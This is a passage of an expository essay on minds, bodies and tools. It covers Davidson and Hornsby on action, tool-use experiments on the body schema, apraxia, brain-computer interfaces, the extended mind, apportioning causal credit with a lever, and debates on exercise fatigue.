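The philosopher Matthew Owen and two colleagues replied in 2025 that this depends on what consciousness is. In an Undark interview, *Why Lab-Grown Brain Cells Might Never Become Conscious* (2025), Owen describes two views. If consciousness is a certain pattern of brain activity, an organoid with that pattern would be conscious, and calling it conscious would be no mistake. If consciousness is instead something that a subject, such as a person or a dog, does by using a brain, an organoid could be conscious only if it were itself a subject. Owen doubts that organoids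 are subjects, but he thinks the question is important.

So the charge of a fallacy can't settle the matter, because it assumes something like the second view. An organoid also isn't part of anyone, so the only remaining argument is that it doesn't behave. That became less clear in 2022, when researchers reported that a single layer of neurons in a dish had learned to play a simple video game like ping-pong, and described the cells as sentient. Owen thinks the cells merely adapted to stimuli, as a grapevine learns to grow up a trellis. He is probably right, but he bases this on how rich the behaviour was, and nobody has shown exactly how rich it has to be.

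### Reasons and causes

Suppose someone asks why the woman's arms pushed down on the iron bar. A physiologist could describe the signals from her brain that made her muscles contract. The woman would say that she wanted to clear the path. Her answer gives a reason, which shows why pushing the bar seemed worth doing to her. Unlike a nerve signal, a reason can be good or bad, and a friend could argue with hers by pointing out that there was an easier way round.

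Many of Wittgenstein's followers concluded that reasons aren't causes. In 1963 the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave an argument against them that most philosophers of action still take seriously. Suppose the woman wants to clear the path and also wants to embarrass her brother. Both are reasons to move the boulder, but she might have acted on only one. Davidson argued that if she did it to clear the path and not to embarrass him, that is because her wish to clear the path caused her to act. We could test this, roughly as Woodward would, by asking whether she would still have moved the boulder if her brother could never have found out.

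Davidson himself showed that a person's reason can cause something to happen without the person doing it on purpose. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and realises that letting go would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hands loosen. His wish caused the man to fall, yet he didn't drop him on purpose. Davidson said that the reason must cause the action in the right way, but he despaired of spelling out what that way is. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it doesn't help those who think that reasons cause nothing, because they still have to explain the difference between the woman's two wishes.

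Davidson thought that reasons could be causes without competing with the nerve signals, because he believed that each mental event is also a physical event. The onset of the woman's wish might be a change in her brain that we can describe in two ways, and only one description shows why pushing the bar made sense to her.

The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby is less willing to look for the reason in the brain. In *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), she defends Dennett's 1969 distinction between explanations that mention people and those that mention parts of their nervous systems. She argues that we can see a mind making a difference only in the first kind. Rupert, in *The Self in the Age of Cognitive Science*, holds that cognitive scientists have found no separate level of persons. He may be right that they don't need one to explain how people remember a list of words, but it is harder to see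 how anyone could explain why the woman was embarrassing her brother without mentioning her or him.

### Where an action begins

Davidson also asked how much of what happens is the woman's action. She leaned on the bar, moved the boulder and cleared the path. He thought these were three descriptions of one action, which was only the movement of her body. In 1971 he wrote that we never do more than move our bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". On this view, her action was finished once she had pushed, and the movements of the bar and the boulder were its physical effects.

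But her arms are also part of nature. If we can separate her from the boulder, perhaps we can separate her from her arms. William James reported a case from the French physician Octave Landry that seems to show such a separation. The patient had lost the feeling in his arm. With his eyes closed, he tried to move it while someone held it down, and he believed that he had succeeded.

In her 1980 book *Actions*, Hornsby argued that actions take place inside the body. We can apply her reasoning to Landry's patient:

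1. The patient tried to move his arm, although it didn't move.
2. If nobody had held it, he would have tried in just the same way, and the trying would have caused the arm to move.
3. To move one's arm is to do something that causes the arm to move.
4. So when a person moves his arm, his action is the trying, which comes before the movement and happens inside him.

The obvious objection is that someone who tries to do something and fails hasn't done it. Landry's patient tried as hard as he would have on any other day, but he didn't move his arm. If the action consisted only of trying, he would have moved it.

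Hornsby can reply that a trying counts as moving an arm only if it works, just as a burn is sunburn only if the sun caused it, though the sun isn't part of the burn. This reply is consistent, but it means that a scientist who could see everything inside the patient's skull would still have to look at his arm to tell whether he had moved it. People who say that brains decide usually want what happens inside the skull to be enough to settle that.

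The objector can also say that the action includes both the trying and the movement, just as a race includes more than the runners leaving the blocks. The case of Landry's patient gives us good evidence about where an action begins but hardly any about where it ends.

He was also an unusual case because he could neither feel nor see his arm, so nothing interrupted or altered his trying. A person with ordinary feeling would have noticed being held down, and would have pushed harder or asked what was going on. When the woman felt the bar slipping and changed her grip, what she was trying to do with her hands changed because of how they were already moving. While she works, her brain and arms are not even nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, and no single trying finishes before the movement starts.

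Even if Hornsby is right about where actions occur, it doesn't follow that the brain acts. It was the patient who tried. Motor cortex activity can't be the same thing as trying, since it also occurs when an alien limb moves against its owner's wishes.

### Whether the dispute is only about words

Some of the dispute is only about wording. We expect a split-brain patient to do exactly the same things whether we say that one hemisphere is ignorant or that signals didn't reach it. *The Nonsense View*, a chapter in Figdor's book, reports that neuroscientists who know about Bennett and Hacker's criticism don't endorse it. They have little reason to endorse it for sentences like these.

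In other cases the wording affects what people try to find out. Different areas of the brain respond to an object's colour, shape and movement, and neuroscientists have asked how the brain binds these into one image, which they call the binding problem. Bennett and Hacker think this question is futile, because nobody looks at an image in the brain and so the brain doesn't have to assemble one. They are right about the image, but some patients with damage to both parietal lobes, towards the back of the brain, may look at a red X and a blue O and report a blue X. We can ask, without mentioning an image in the brain, why those patients make mistakes that other people don't. *Progress and ongoing conceptual challenges* (2026) argues that ascribing thoughts and emotions to brains still biases experiments and theories, though misleading wording does much less harm when researchers have a clear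 test of what they mean.

In *Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited*, Dänzer suggests applying the distinction between persons and their parts to statements first, and only then to explanations. This is useful because one explanation can contain both kinds of statement. In the earlier case, the woman has had a lobotomy and sits down beside the boulder. "The surgeon cut these fibres" is about her brain, and it may explain why she behaves differently from last year. "She no longer cares whether the path is clear" is about her, and it explains why telling her about the lever won't help. We can't learn from "Her brain decided to stay put" what in her brain would have to change for her to get up, or what might persuade her to, even though it sounds more scientific than the other two statements.

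## How tools extend what a person can do

Suppose that the woman does get up and fetch the iron bar. It is 1.5 metres long, and she rests it on a small stone 15 cm from the end under the boulder, which leaves 135 cm on her side. A lever balances when

F₁ × d₁ = F₂ × d₂

where F₁ is the force she applies, d₁ is its distance from the small stone, and F₂ and d₂ are the force on the boulder and its distance from the stone. Her side is nine times as long as the other. If she leans on the end with a force of 400 newtons, roughly the weight of a 40 kg sack, the bar pushes up on the boulder with 3,600. In exchange, she has to push her end down by 45 cm to raise the boulder by 5 cm. The bar multiplies her force but adds no energy, so her body still does all the work.

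Tools most obviously extend a person's force and reach. Some researchers think that using a tool also alters the body schema, the nervous system's working record of the body's position and size, which guides movement. Some philosophers think that certain tools, such as a notebook, can become part of the user's mind. None of these claims implies the others. A crane gives its driver enormous force, but nobody supposes that it is part of her mind. A notebook might be part of a man's memory without altering his body schema. People who say that a tool "becomes part of you" rarely specify which of these effects they mean.

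### Monkeys with rakes

Japanese macaques don't normally use tools in the wild, but *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* reports that they can learn to pull in food with a rake after two weeks of intensive training. In *Coding of modified body schema during tool use by macaque postcentral neurones*, Iriki, Tanaka and Iwamura (1996) recorded brain cells in trained monkeys that responded both when something touched the monkey's hand and when the monkey saw something near it. After the monkey had raked in food for a short time, some of these cells also responded to things it saw along the rake, or anywhere the rake could reach. Iriki and his colleagues suggested that the monkeys' brains had incorporated the rake into their schema of the hand.

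A later review, *Against cortical reorganisation*, is much more sceptical. The experiment used only two monkeys. It included a useful control, since holding the rake without using it did not produce the effect. But the researchers tested the cells by moving pieces of food towards the hand, and the responses disappeared when they used something inedible. The cells may therefore have been responding to the prospect of food, or to small movements the monkeys made in anticipation. The researchers also didn't measure whether the responsive area had grown by the length of the rake.

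A monkey with a rake can correctly expect to get food that would otherwise be out of reach. If the cells signalled that expectation, the experiment showed that the monkeys knew they could reach farther, but not that their brains represented their arms as longer.

### Arms that seem longer

*Tool-use induces morphological updating of the body schema* (Cardinali, Frassinetti and colleagues, 2009) tested whether using a tool changes how people move afterwards. Volunteers picked up a block 35 cm away, first with a bare hand, then with a 40 cm mechanical grabber, then with a bare hand again. After using the grabber, they took longer to reach their top speed, and that speed was lower. Their fingers closed on the block much as before. Pointing, which they had not practised with the grabber, changed in the same way.

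Slower reaching can be evidence of a longer arm. Martel, Cardinali and colleagues (2016) point out in *Tool-use: An open window into body representation and its plasticity* that people with naturally long arms also reach this way, with later and lower peaks in speed.

Tiredness doesn't explain the change, because 17 people who practised with a wrist weight as heavy as the grabber moved just as they had before. The grabber's effects on movement lasted at least 10 to 15 minutes. In another experiment, 12 blindfolded people pointed to where they felt touches on one arm. After using the grabber with that arm, they pointed to places farther apart when touched on the elbow and fingertip.

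The neuroscientist Michael Arbib offered a simpler explanation in The Scientist's *Tool use alters brain's map of body*. He suggested that people who have just put down a tool move less confidently, and so more slowly. Another researcher, Angelo Maravita, replied that their movements remained precise and that only the measures linked to arm length had changed. The wrist-weight test doesn't rule out Arbib's explanation, because people wearing the weight kept reaching with their own hand and never had to switch back from a tool. The experiment with touches is harder for him to explain, since hesitation wouldn't make people place their elbow farther from their fingertip. Arbib suggested that the volunteers' sense of the space around them, rather than of the arm, might have changed.

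Other evidence favours a change in how the brain represents the arm. The review *Body Schema plasticity of the arm* includes a 2012 study by Maravita and others, who asked people to estimate the midpoint of their forearm before and after training with a tool. They concluded that using tools that extend a person's reach alters the brain's record of the body's dimensions.

### Attention to the tip

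The neuroscientist Nicholas Holmes thinks attention explains many of the reported effects of tools on the space around the body. Someone using a rake to reach food attends to the rake's tip, so she will notice a light there more readily, whether or not her body schema has changed.

In *Tool-use*, Holmes, Sanabria and colleagues (2007) tested whether tools extend the space that the brain treats as near the hand. In five experiments, 120 people had to identify touches while lights appeared nearby. When people held a single tool on the right, lights on the right affected their answers more than lights on the left. When they held a tool in each hand, the difference disappeared, presumably because the two tools drew attention equally to both sides. The researchers concluded that the tools had shifted attention rather than extended the space near the hand.

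Brain scans support the idea. In *The Multisensory Attentional Consequences of Tool Use* (2008), Holmes, Spence and colleagues asked people to press a 75 cm rod against a vibrating target, identify the vibration and ignore a light. Parts of the participants' visual cortex responded more strongly to the light when the tip of the rod was beside it than when the tip was on the other side.

*Tool use moves the peri-personal space from the hand to the tip* sets out three ways, distinguished by Holmes, that a tool might change the space around the hand. That space might stretch along the whole tool, the brain might add a separate area around the tip, or the area might move from the hand to the tip. Of these changes, only the first would be much like growing a longer arm.

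Attention explains the effects of lights well, but it explains the findings of Cardinali and her colleagues less well. Their volunteers reached differently after putting the grabber down, and the blindfolded ones saw no lights.

### Feeling through a rod

A blind woman who taps a kerb with her cane feels the kerb at the end of the cane, although all the nerve endings involved are in her body. In 2018 Luke Miller and his colleagues in Lyon found that people can also feel where along a rod something hits it. *Tools*, an announcement from the French medical research institute Inserm, reports that people who couldn't see the rod located taps on it as accurately as taps on their own arm. A rod vibrates differently depending on where something strikes it, and a computer model of the skin's receptors could locate the strike from these vibrations.

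Miller, Fabio and colleagues (2023), in *A Somatosensory Computation That Unifies Limbs and Tools*, looked for a more specific resemblance. People locate touches on the forearm most precisely near the wrist and elbow, and least precisely in between. One explanation is that the brain estimates how far the touch is from each end and then combines the estimates, as a surveyor does with two landmarks. Each estimate gets less reliable with distance. If the typical errors are σ₁ and σ₂, the typical error of the best combined estimate, σ, is given by

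σ² = σ₁²σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

Suppose a person locates a tap on a metre-long rod by combining two estimates, its distance from the handle and its distance from the tip, and the typical error in each is 2 cm plus a tenth of the distance. For a tap 10 cm from the handle, the two errors are 3 cm and 11 cm, and the combined error is about 2.9 cm. For a tap in the middle, both errors are 7 cm, and the combined error is about 5 cm. People holding real rods were also most precise near the handle and the tip.

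Brain recordings show similarities between how the brain handles touch on the body and touch on a tool. *Somatosensory Cortex Efficiently Processes Touch Located Beyond the Body* reports that the brain processes touches on the arm and on a tool in similar stages. *Alpha oscillations reflect similar mapping mechanisms for localizing touch* found almost identical patterns of brain waves across the scalp when people located touches on a hand and on a tool.

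*Against cortical reorganisation* objects that this is hardly surprising. The receptors are in the hand in both cases, so the brain may simply be processing signals from the hand as usual. Similarly, a mechanic can tell by ear which cylinder is misfiring without the engine being part of her ear. The best reply to this objection is the pattern of errors, which follows the ends of the rod even though there are no receptors there. But this reply isn't conclusive, because vibrations from taps near the ends might just be easier to tell apart.

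Longo, Forde and colleagues (2026), in *Precise tactile localization on tools in two dimensions*, replaced the rod with a square board 23 cm across. Twenty people held it out of sight between the thumb and fingertips of the left hand while an experimenter tapped one of 36 marked spots. They then clicked on the matching place in a picture of the board. The researchers scored how closely the clicks followed the taps, on a scale where guessing would average 0 and perfect answers would give 1. The average score was 0.84 from side to side and 0.43 along the direction the hand pointed.

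People are also more precise from side to side when they locate touches on the hand itself. When another 18 people turned their forearm by 90 degrees, the more precise direction on the board turned with it. Longo and colleagues take this as evidence that the brain locates touches on the board with the same system it uses for the hand. But turning the forearm also turned the grip, and the researchers acknowledge that the grip may have made one direction easier.

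### What experts' brains show

*Expert Tool Users Show Increased Differentiation between Visual Representations* (Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues, 2021) compared 12 novices with seven people who picked up litter in London with a gripping tool, one of them for ten years. In a scanner, both groups watched videos of hands, litter pickers and tongs grasping things, while the researchers examined part of the visual system that responds to hands and tools. The experts' brain activity for the litter picker was less like their activity for hands than the novices' was, and five of the seven experts showed this difference individually. If practice turned a tool into something like a limb, the experts' activity for the two should have been more alike than the novices'.

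The study was small, and watching a tool is different from using one. An expert could see a litter picker as nothing like a hand and still reach as if her arm were longer after using it. But the result counts against the general claim that the brain comes to treat a familiar tool as a limb.

*Against cortical reorganisation* goes further and finds no strong evidence that a tool becomes an extension of the body. That seems too sweeping, given the reaching experiments. The neuroscientist Tamar Makin co-authored both that review and the litter picker study, and Alessandro Farnè co-authored the studies using the grabber, rod and board. It would help if more groups without a position in the dispute repeated the main experiments.

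Some of the disagreement also arises because "embodiment" can mean different things. *Age-related differences in embodying a tool under visual deprivation* distinguishes between a change in the body schema, the feeling that a tool belongs to one's body, and the feeling of controlling it. A carpenter controls her hammer, and using it may briefly change how she moves her arm, but she doesn't feel that she has lost a hand when she puts it down.

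### When the hand works but the tool doesn't

Damage to the left side of the brain can leave people unable to use everyday tools, a disorder neurologists call apraxia of tool use. The damage usually includes the lower part of the left parietal lobe. *Contribution of the posterior parietal cortex in reaching, grasping, and using objects* notes that apraxia affects both sides of the body. A patient whose right arm is paralysed may therefore misuse tools with the left hand, even though it isn't weak. Osiurak and Massen (2014), in *The cognitive and neural bases of human tool use*, describe patients who light a candle correctly and then try to smoke it.

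Osiurak (2013), in *Apraxia of tool use is not a matter of affordances*, argues that people work out how to use tools by reasoning about mechanics. Someone with a nail and no hammer looks for something hard and heavy, such as a stone, and then moves her arm in whatever way will bring it down on the nail. Osiurak questions the common explanation that the brain stores the movements for each familiar tool, such as the swing of a hammer, and that patients with apraxia have lost them.

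Researchers can test these accounts with unfamiliar tools. In one task, an examiner asks a patient to get a target out of a box using a choice of tools the patient has never seen. *Effects of dividing attention on memory for declarative and procedural aspects*, a commentary on research into tool use, points out that stored movements can't help, because nobody has any for a new tool. The hard part is choosing the right tool. Yet people with left brain damage who struggle with familiar tools also tend to struggle with this task.

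In *Tool use disorders after left brain damage*, Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues (2014) combined results from 36 papers and found signs of the same link. Patients had the most difficulty miming the use of a tool and the least using a real one. This fits Osiurak's account, because a real hammer and nail give the patient something to reason about. It also fits the idea that movements are stored, since the feel of the handle might help the patient recall the right swing.

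Two difficulties that occur together need not have the same cause. Many patients with apraxia also can't copy meaningless gestures, and *The neural basis of human tool use* suggests that this may be only because strokes damage large areas and the two abilities rely on neighbouring parts of the parietal lobe. Difficulties with familiar and unfamiliar tools could occur together for the same reason. A patient who could no longer solve mechanical problems but still used a hammer, a key and a tin opener perfectly well would be strong evidence against the view that using familiar tools always requires reasoning.

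*The neural basis of human tool use* gives a reason to doubt that apraxia is just a problem with positioning the hand. Patients do worse with tools than with hand actions that make the same demands on posture. The paper suggests that using familiar tools may involve both knowing their usual purpose and working out from their structure what they could do. *Is There Really a Loss of Agency in Patients With Apraxia* reports that people can lose knowledge about tools but still be able to use them, or keep the knowledge but lose the ability.

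Mechanical reasoning doesn't seem to explain why the patient put the candle in his mouth, since nothing about the mechanics of a candle prevents this. He may have confused what candles are for with what cigarettes are for, or retrieved the wrong movement.

Stored movements probably explain some of an expert's speed, because a carpenter who has driven thousands of nails doesn't need to work out each blow. But they can't explain how anyone uses a tool for the first time. If the woman had never levered up a boulder before, she had no stored movement to retrieve, and she had to see that something long and stiff would lift it.

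### Speaking and moving without muscles

A brain-computer interface helps people who know what they want to do but can't move the muscles to do it. It turns brain activity into text, sound or movement. To restore speech, surgeons place electrodes in a part of the motor cortex that controls the mouth and throat. When the person tries to speak, a program estimates which speech sounds they are attempting. A language model then helps choose the most likely sentence.

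In 2023 surgeons at the University of California, Davis, implanted 256 electrodes in a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. After half an hour of practice, the system got 99.6% of his words right from a vocabulary of 50. The team then expanded the vocabulary to 125,000 words. In 2025 they reported that he had used the system for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, at an average of 56 words a minute, about a third of the speed of ordinary conversation. In formal tests, the system got fewer than 1% of the words wrong. In everyday use, where only he knew what he meant to say, he rated about 92% of his sentences as at least mostly correct.

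The same man also tested a version that produced a synthetic voice about a fortieth of a second after he tried to speak. Listeners understood a little under 60% of the words. Accuracy was lower partly because a system that fast can't use the rest of a sentence to identify a word.

Other interfaces decode attempts to move the fingers. In a study first reported in 2025, a paralysed person typed 22 words a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, by trying to move their fingers as if typing on an ordinary keyboard. In another, a man with a spinal cord injury hit 76 targets a minute with virtual fingers, then used them to fly a simulated drone.

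All of these people needed brain surgery, computers and a team of engineers, and they had to practise so that the programs could learn to interpret their brain activity. The man with ALS could eventually use his interface at home without researchers present, but he still needed a carer to connect it.

These results support part of the popular picture of the brain giving orders, because his brain still produced usable speech signals when his muscles could no longer carry them out. But he also uses his eyes to control what he says, watching the words appear on a screen and correcting mistakes. The interface restores a way to act, and it could do that without becoming part of his mind. This is less clear when the language model offers a word he hadn't settled on and he accepts it, because the computer has then done some of the choosing.

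### Otto's notebook

In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that objects outside the body can be part of a person's mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this view, the extended mind, from the weaker claim that people use their surroundings to make thinking easier. Clark and Chalmers's main example compares two people who want to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York:

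1. Inga hears about an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. She believed that it was on 53rd Street even before she called the address to mind.
2. That counted as a belief because the information was stored in her memory, ready to guide her when she needed it.
3. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and goes to the museum.
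4. The information in the notebook does the same job for Otto that memory does for Inga.
5. If two pieces of information do the same job, it doesn't matter that one is inside the head and the other is outside.
6. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up, and his notebook is part of what made this true.

Otto uses his notebook without thinking about it, much as Inga uses her memory. An obvious objection is that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers answer that we could just as well say Inga believed only that the address was in her memory, which nobody finds natural.

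"The Extended Mind", by Andy Clark and David Chalmers, argues that a notebook can be part of the mind of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on it to remember things. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it, can consult it easily and trusts what it contains. The paper also suggests that he must have accepted the information at some point in the past. These conditions are meant to avoid counting every book in the library as part of his mind. A website he has never visited fails most of them, even if he could find it on his phone in a few seconds.

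Adams and Aizawa object to the extended mind, as they do to embodied cognition, because they think something can interact with a mind without being part of it. In their example, a pencil doesn't think that two plus two makes four just because a mathematician is using it. By the same reasoning, Otto's notebook isn't part of his memory, however often he consults it.

Clark has a good answer to the joke, similar to the one defenders of embodied cognition gave. A piece of Inga's brain on a laboratory bench wouldn't believe anything about museums, but it could still have been part of what stored her belief. Clark and Chalmers base their conclusion that the notebook is part of Otto's mind on what it does (premises 4 and 5), not merely on his close connection with it.

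Adams and Aizawa have other arguments against those premises. Pepper (2014) defends the extended mind in *Pushing the Boundaries of Consciousness and Cognition* and divides their criticism into arguments about science, coupling and content. The argument about science is that human memory has features a notebook lacks. For example, Inga is more likely to remember the first and last items on a shopping list than those in the middle, but Otto can read every line of his notebook equally well. The argument about content is that ink on paper means something only because people have agreed on what it means, whereas a thought doesn't need such an agreement.

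Clark can answer the argument about science by imagining a Martian who stores addresses perfectly. We would hardly deny that she remembered them just because she never forgot the middle of a list. So Otto's notebook does the same job as memory if that means guiding what someone does, but not if it means working in the same way as human memory. Which meaning to use depends on what we want to explain. A psychologist studying forgetting has good reason to leave the notebook out, while a friend who wants to know why Otto went to 53rd Street has good reason to include it.

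Both sides expect Otto to get lost if someone steals his notebook, so watching him won't settle whether the notebook is part of his mind. The answer could still matter morally, because on Clark and Chalmers's view the thief would damage Otto's mind as well as take his property.

In a 2025 article, Clark applied the idea to generative AI, programs that produce text and images on request. He argued that people have always used tools to think, and that new ones need not make their minds poorer. He pointed to human Go players, who began to play more original moves after a program beat the best of them. But a chatbot differs from Otto's notebook in that it can give its user a false answer he has never seen before, let alone accepted. Clark recognises this danger and says people will have to learn when to trust such programs.

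### Who can use a tool

A tool such as a rake eases a bodily limit only for someone who can think of it, make it or learn to use it. It won't help a person with apraxia reach anything if he can't work out what to do with it. The macaques could pull in food with a rake only after people had made it for them and spent two weeks teaching them to use it.

Some devices work without any understanding or effort from the user. A pacemaker keeps a man's heart beating even if he is asleep or has no idea how it works. But an engineer had to design it and a surgeon had to learn to fit it, so the understanding came from other people, as it does for most of the tools people inherit. If the woman's brother had seen her move the boulder, he could have moved the next one without having thought of the lever himself, though he would still have had to lean on the bar.

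## Whether one person's limits lie in the mind or the muscles

The woman's brother had strong arms and an iron bar, and lacked only the idea of a lever. That idea was his binding limit, meaning the one factor whose improvement would have raised his performance when improving the others would not. If he had known about levers but had a broken wrist, the wrist would have been the binding limit. If he had lacked the idea and also had a broken wrist, he would have had no single binding limit, because learning about levers or healing the wrist would not have been enough alone.

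### What limits her depends on what we could change

Suppose rolling the boulder takes an upward force of 1,800 newtons, and the woman can push with 400. The ground is soft, so this time she has to rest the bar 25 cm from the boulder's end instead of 15. That leaves 125 cm on her side, and the bar multiplies her force by five instead of nine.

| Her own force | Force on the boulder without a lever | Force with a 5-to-1 lever |
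|---|---|---|
| 200 N | 200 N | 1,000 N |
| 400 N | 400 N | 2,000 N |
| 800 N | 800 N | 4,000 N |

She narrowly succeeds with 400 newtons of force and the lever. She would fail without the idea of a lever, even if she were twice as strong, and she would also fail with the lever if she were half as strong.

A better idea could help the weaker woman in the top row nearly as much as doubling her strength, even though she already has the lever and strength seems to be what limits her. Suppose she notices a patch of firm ground that lets her move the small stone back to 15 cm. The bar now multiplies her 200 newtons by nine, giving exactly 1,800, and she needs only a little more to tip the boulder. Whether we say that her strength or her ingenuity limits her depends on whether we were considering moving the stone.

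What limits her therefore depends on the task and on which changes are possible. A trainer with six months and a teacher with five minutes can give different answers about her, and both can be right.

### Why nobody can divide the credit

We can't divide the credit for the 2,000 newtons between the lever and her arms by measuring how much force would be lost without each, because the shares would add up to more than 100%. Removing the lever would take away 1,600 newtons, or 80% of the force, and removing her arms would take away all of it.

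We could instead start with a woman who can exert 200 newtons and has no lever, then add the improvements one at a time. If she gets stronger first, the extra strength adds 200 newtons and the lever then adds 1,600. If she gets the lever first, it adds 800 and the extra strength then adds 1,000. She reaches 2,000 newtons either way, but her added strength accounts for 11% of the gain in the first order and 56% in the second.

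This doesn't happen when causes add. If her brother pushes beside her with 300 newtons, they push with 700 together, and 300 of that is his whether he arrived first or second. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (2006, first published in 1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrates the point with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure what each contributed by counting bricks. But if one only makes the mortar and the other lays all the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the amounts of mortar and brick in the wall. The philosopher Elliott Sober took up the same problem in a 1988 paper on apportioning causal responsibility.

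Logarithms would remove the problem of order, but they wouldn't measure how much of the boulder's movement was due to her arms. Doubling her strength and adding a fivefold lever together multiply the force by ten. Since log 2 is about 30% of log 10, strength would get 30% and the lever 70%. These are shares of a tenfold increase from a starting point that somebody had to choose.

Lewontin was writing about genes and environment, where scientists had avoided the problem by asking instead how much of the variation among people is associated with each factor. We can ask the same about moving a boulder. Suppose ten people each have a bar and can push with 400 newtons, but only five know about levers. Knowledge then explains all the differences in their success. In a second group, all ten know about levers but five can push with only 200 newtons, so strength explains all the differences. The boulder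 and the laws of mechanics are the same in both groups.

Such a result describes a particular population, as Lewontin stresses. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, likewise says that one factor may well explain more of the variation in a population, even though it makes no sense to credit one factor over the other in a single case. So even if people in some town differ more in their ideas than in their muscles, it doesn't follow that any one of them needs a better idea.

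### What stops an exhausted cyclist

We can calculate what the boulder requires, but it is much harder to tell what stops a cyclist who has pedalled to exhaustion, because her feeling that her legs have given out may be wrong.

The traditional explanation, which goes back to the British physiologist A. V. Hill in the 1920s, is that the heart can't deliver oxygen fast enough. The rate at which the body uses oxygen is

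V = Q × (a − v)

where Q is the amount of blood the heart pumps each minute, and a and v are the amounts of oxygen in each litre of blood leaving the heart and returning to it. If her heart pumps 20 litres a minute, and each litre leaves with 200 ml of oxygen and comes back with 50, she uses 3 litres of oxygen a minute. To work harder for long, she would need more. Athletes who receive extra red blood cells, which raise a, can indeed use more oxygen and keep going for longer.

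The South African physiologist Tim Noakes argued that the brain stops exercise before the body fails. According to *The Central Governor Model of Exercise Regulation Teaches Us Precious Little*, an article critical of his model, his central claim is that the brain subconsciously uses signals from the body to regulate exertion and prevent serious damage, for example to a heart muscle short of blood. *What Is the Evidence That Dietary Macronutrient Composition Influences Exercise Performance?* says the brain would do this by controlling how many muscle fibres the motor cortex activates.

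The effect of extra red cells can't settle the dispute, because a brain that limits effort to protect the body would also allow more work when the blood carried more oxygen. Noakes's supporters point out that tired muscles don't run out of ATP, the molecule that powers their contractions. But according to the same review, chemical changes inside the muscle might reduce its use of ATP first, protecting the supply without the brain's help. Runners often speed up near the finish, which is better evidence of a reserve, although it may show only that they had paced themselves sensibly.

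A more direct approach is to test whether people can do more than their "maximum". In 1961 Michio Ikai and Arthur Steinhaus had volunteers pull as hard as they could with one forearm, once a minute for half an hour. On average, the volunteers pulled about 7% harder just after someone fired a starting pistol behind them, 12% harder when they shouted, and 26% harder under hypnosis. In a 1966 review, the psychologist Theodore Barber suggested that the hypnotic trance itself added little, since encouraging people who were awake could work about as well.

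Physiologists can also give the muscle or its nerve an electric pulse during a maximal effort. If the brain is already driving the muscle fully, the pulse adds nothing. Otherwise the muscle twitches, and

activation = 1 − (extra force during the effort ÷ force from the same pulse at rest)

If a pulse produces 40 newtons at rest and adds 2 during the effort, activation is 95%. When Patrick Merton tried this on a thumb muscle in 1954, he detected no added force. Later, more sensitive tests have usually detected a small twitch, with activation above 90% in many muscles when people are rested and trying hard.

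At 95% activation, a perfect effort would add only about 5% to a person's strength. Hypnosis can't have added 26% to pulls that were already so close to the limit, so Ikai and Steinhaus's volunteers were probably holding back, perhaps because they had been pulling on the same device for half an hour. This is evidence that people don't always try as hard as they think, but it doesn't support the popular belief that we normally can't use most of our strength.

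Prolonged exercise might be different. In 2010 the physiologists Samuele Marcora and Walter Staiano had ten rugby players pedal at an average of 242 watts until they couldn't go on, which took about ten minutes. The players stopped because they thought they could no longer produce 242 watts, but in a five-second sprint immediately afterwards they averaged 731 watts, about three times as much.

Someone who can sprint for five seconds might still be unable to ride for another five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show how much longer the players could have lasted. The players may also have pedalled faster in the sprint, and muscles produce different amounts of power at different speeds. In 2016 Carrie Ferguson and her colleagues kept the pedalling speed the same and tested endurance-trained men at the end of a ride that got steadily harder. They found no power in reserve. The two rides were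 different, so both results may be right, but the later one makes it hard to claim that exhausted muscles always have plenty of power left.

Marcora doesn't believe in Noakes's governor either. *A Methodological Framework to Capture Neuromuscular Fatigue Mechanisms Under Stress* reports his objection that a subconscious governor conflicts with conscious control of effort, and that the theory leaves out motivators such as prizes. On his account, people stop when the task demands the most effort they think success requires. If so, making exercise feel harder should make people stop sooner, even if nothing has changed in their muscles.

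*Bridging Exercise Science, Cognitive Psychology, and Medical Practice* recounts an early hint that mental fatigue reduces physical endurance. In 1891, the Italian physiologist Angelo Mosso reported that two fellow professors had less muscular endurance after long lectures and oral examinations. Marcora's team tested the idea in 2009. Sixteen people cycled to exhaustion twice, once after 90 minutes on a demanding computer task and once after 90 minutes of documentaries. They lasted an average of 640 seconds after the task, about 15% less than the 754 seconds they lasted after the documentaries. Their hearts and muscles responded much the same way both times, but the ride felt harder after the task.

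Later work has weakened this result. In 2020 Darías Holgado and colleagues reviewed the experiments on mental fatigue and found that most were small and that journals had probably favoured positive results, so the real effect may be much smaller than reported. In 2023 Holgado and another team matched the difficulty of the mental task to each person and found that the task had no effect on exercise. Volunteers also know whether they have done a tedious task, and those who have may expect to do badly afterwards.

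*Central and Peripheral Fatigue in Physical Exercise Explained*, a 2022 review, says that fatigue can't be split into a part in the nervous system and a part in the muscles. The muscle tests do separate the two to some extent, but assigning each a share of the lost force raises the same problem as with the lever. As a rough model, let force be the brain's drive multiplied by what the muscle can produce. If drive falls to 90% and the muscle's capacity to 70%, force falls to 63%, a loss of 37 points. The muscle accounts for 30 of those points and the brain for 7 if we count the muscle first, but 27 and 10 if we count the brain first.

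A person's main limit can also change from day to day. *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation Enhances Exercise Performance* lists a model in which people stop because their core body temperature gets too high. A cyclist limited by her legs in April might be limited by her temperature in July, and better judgment would then help her mainly by leading her to ride early in the morning, when it is cooler.

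### What people can keep up for months

Over months, effort seems to have a limit that motivation can't raise very far. In 2019 Caitlin Thurber and colleagues measured the energy use of people running across the United States, who covered about a marathon a day, six days a week, and compared it with data from other long events. The longer the event, the less energy people used each day, with daily use levelling off at about 2.5 times what the body uses at rest.

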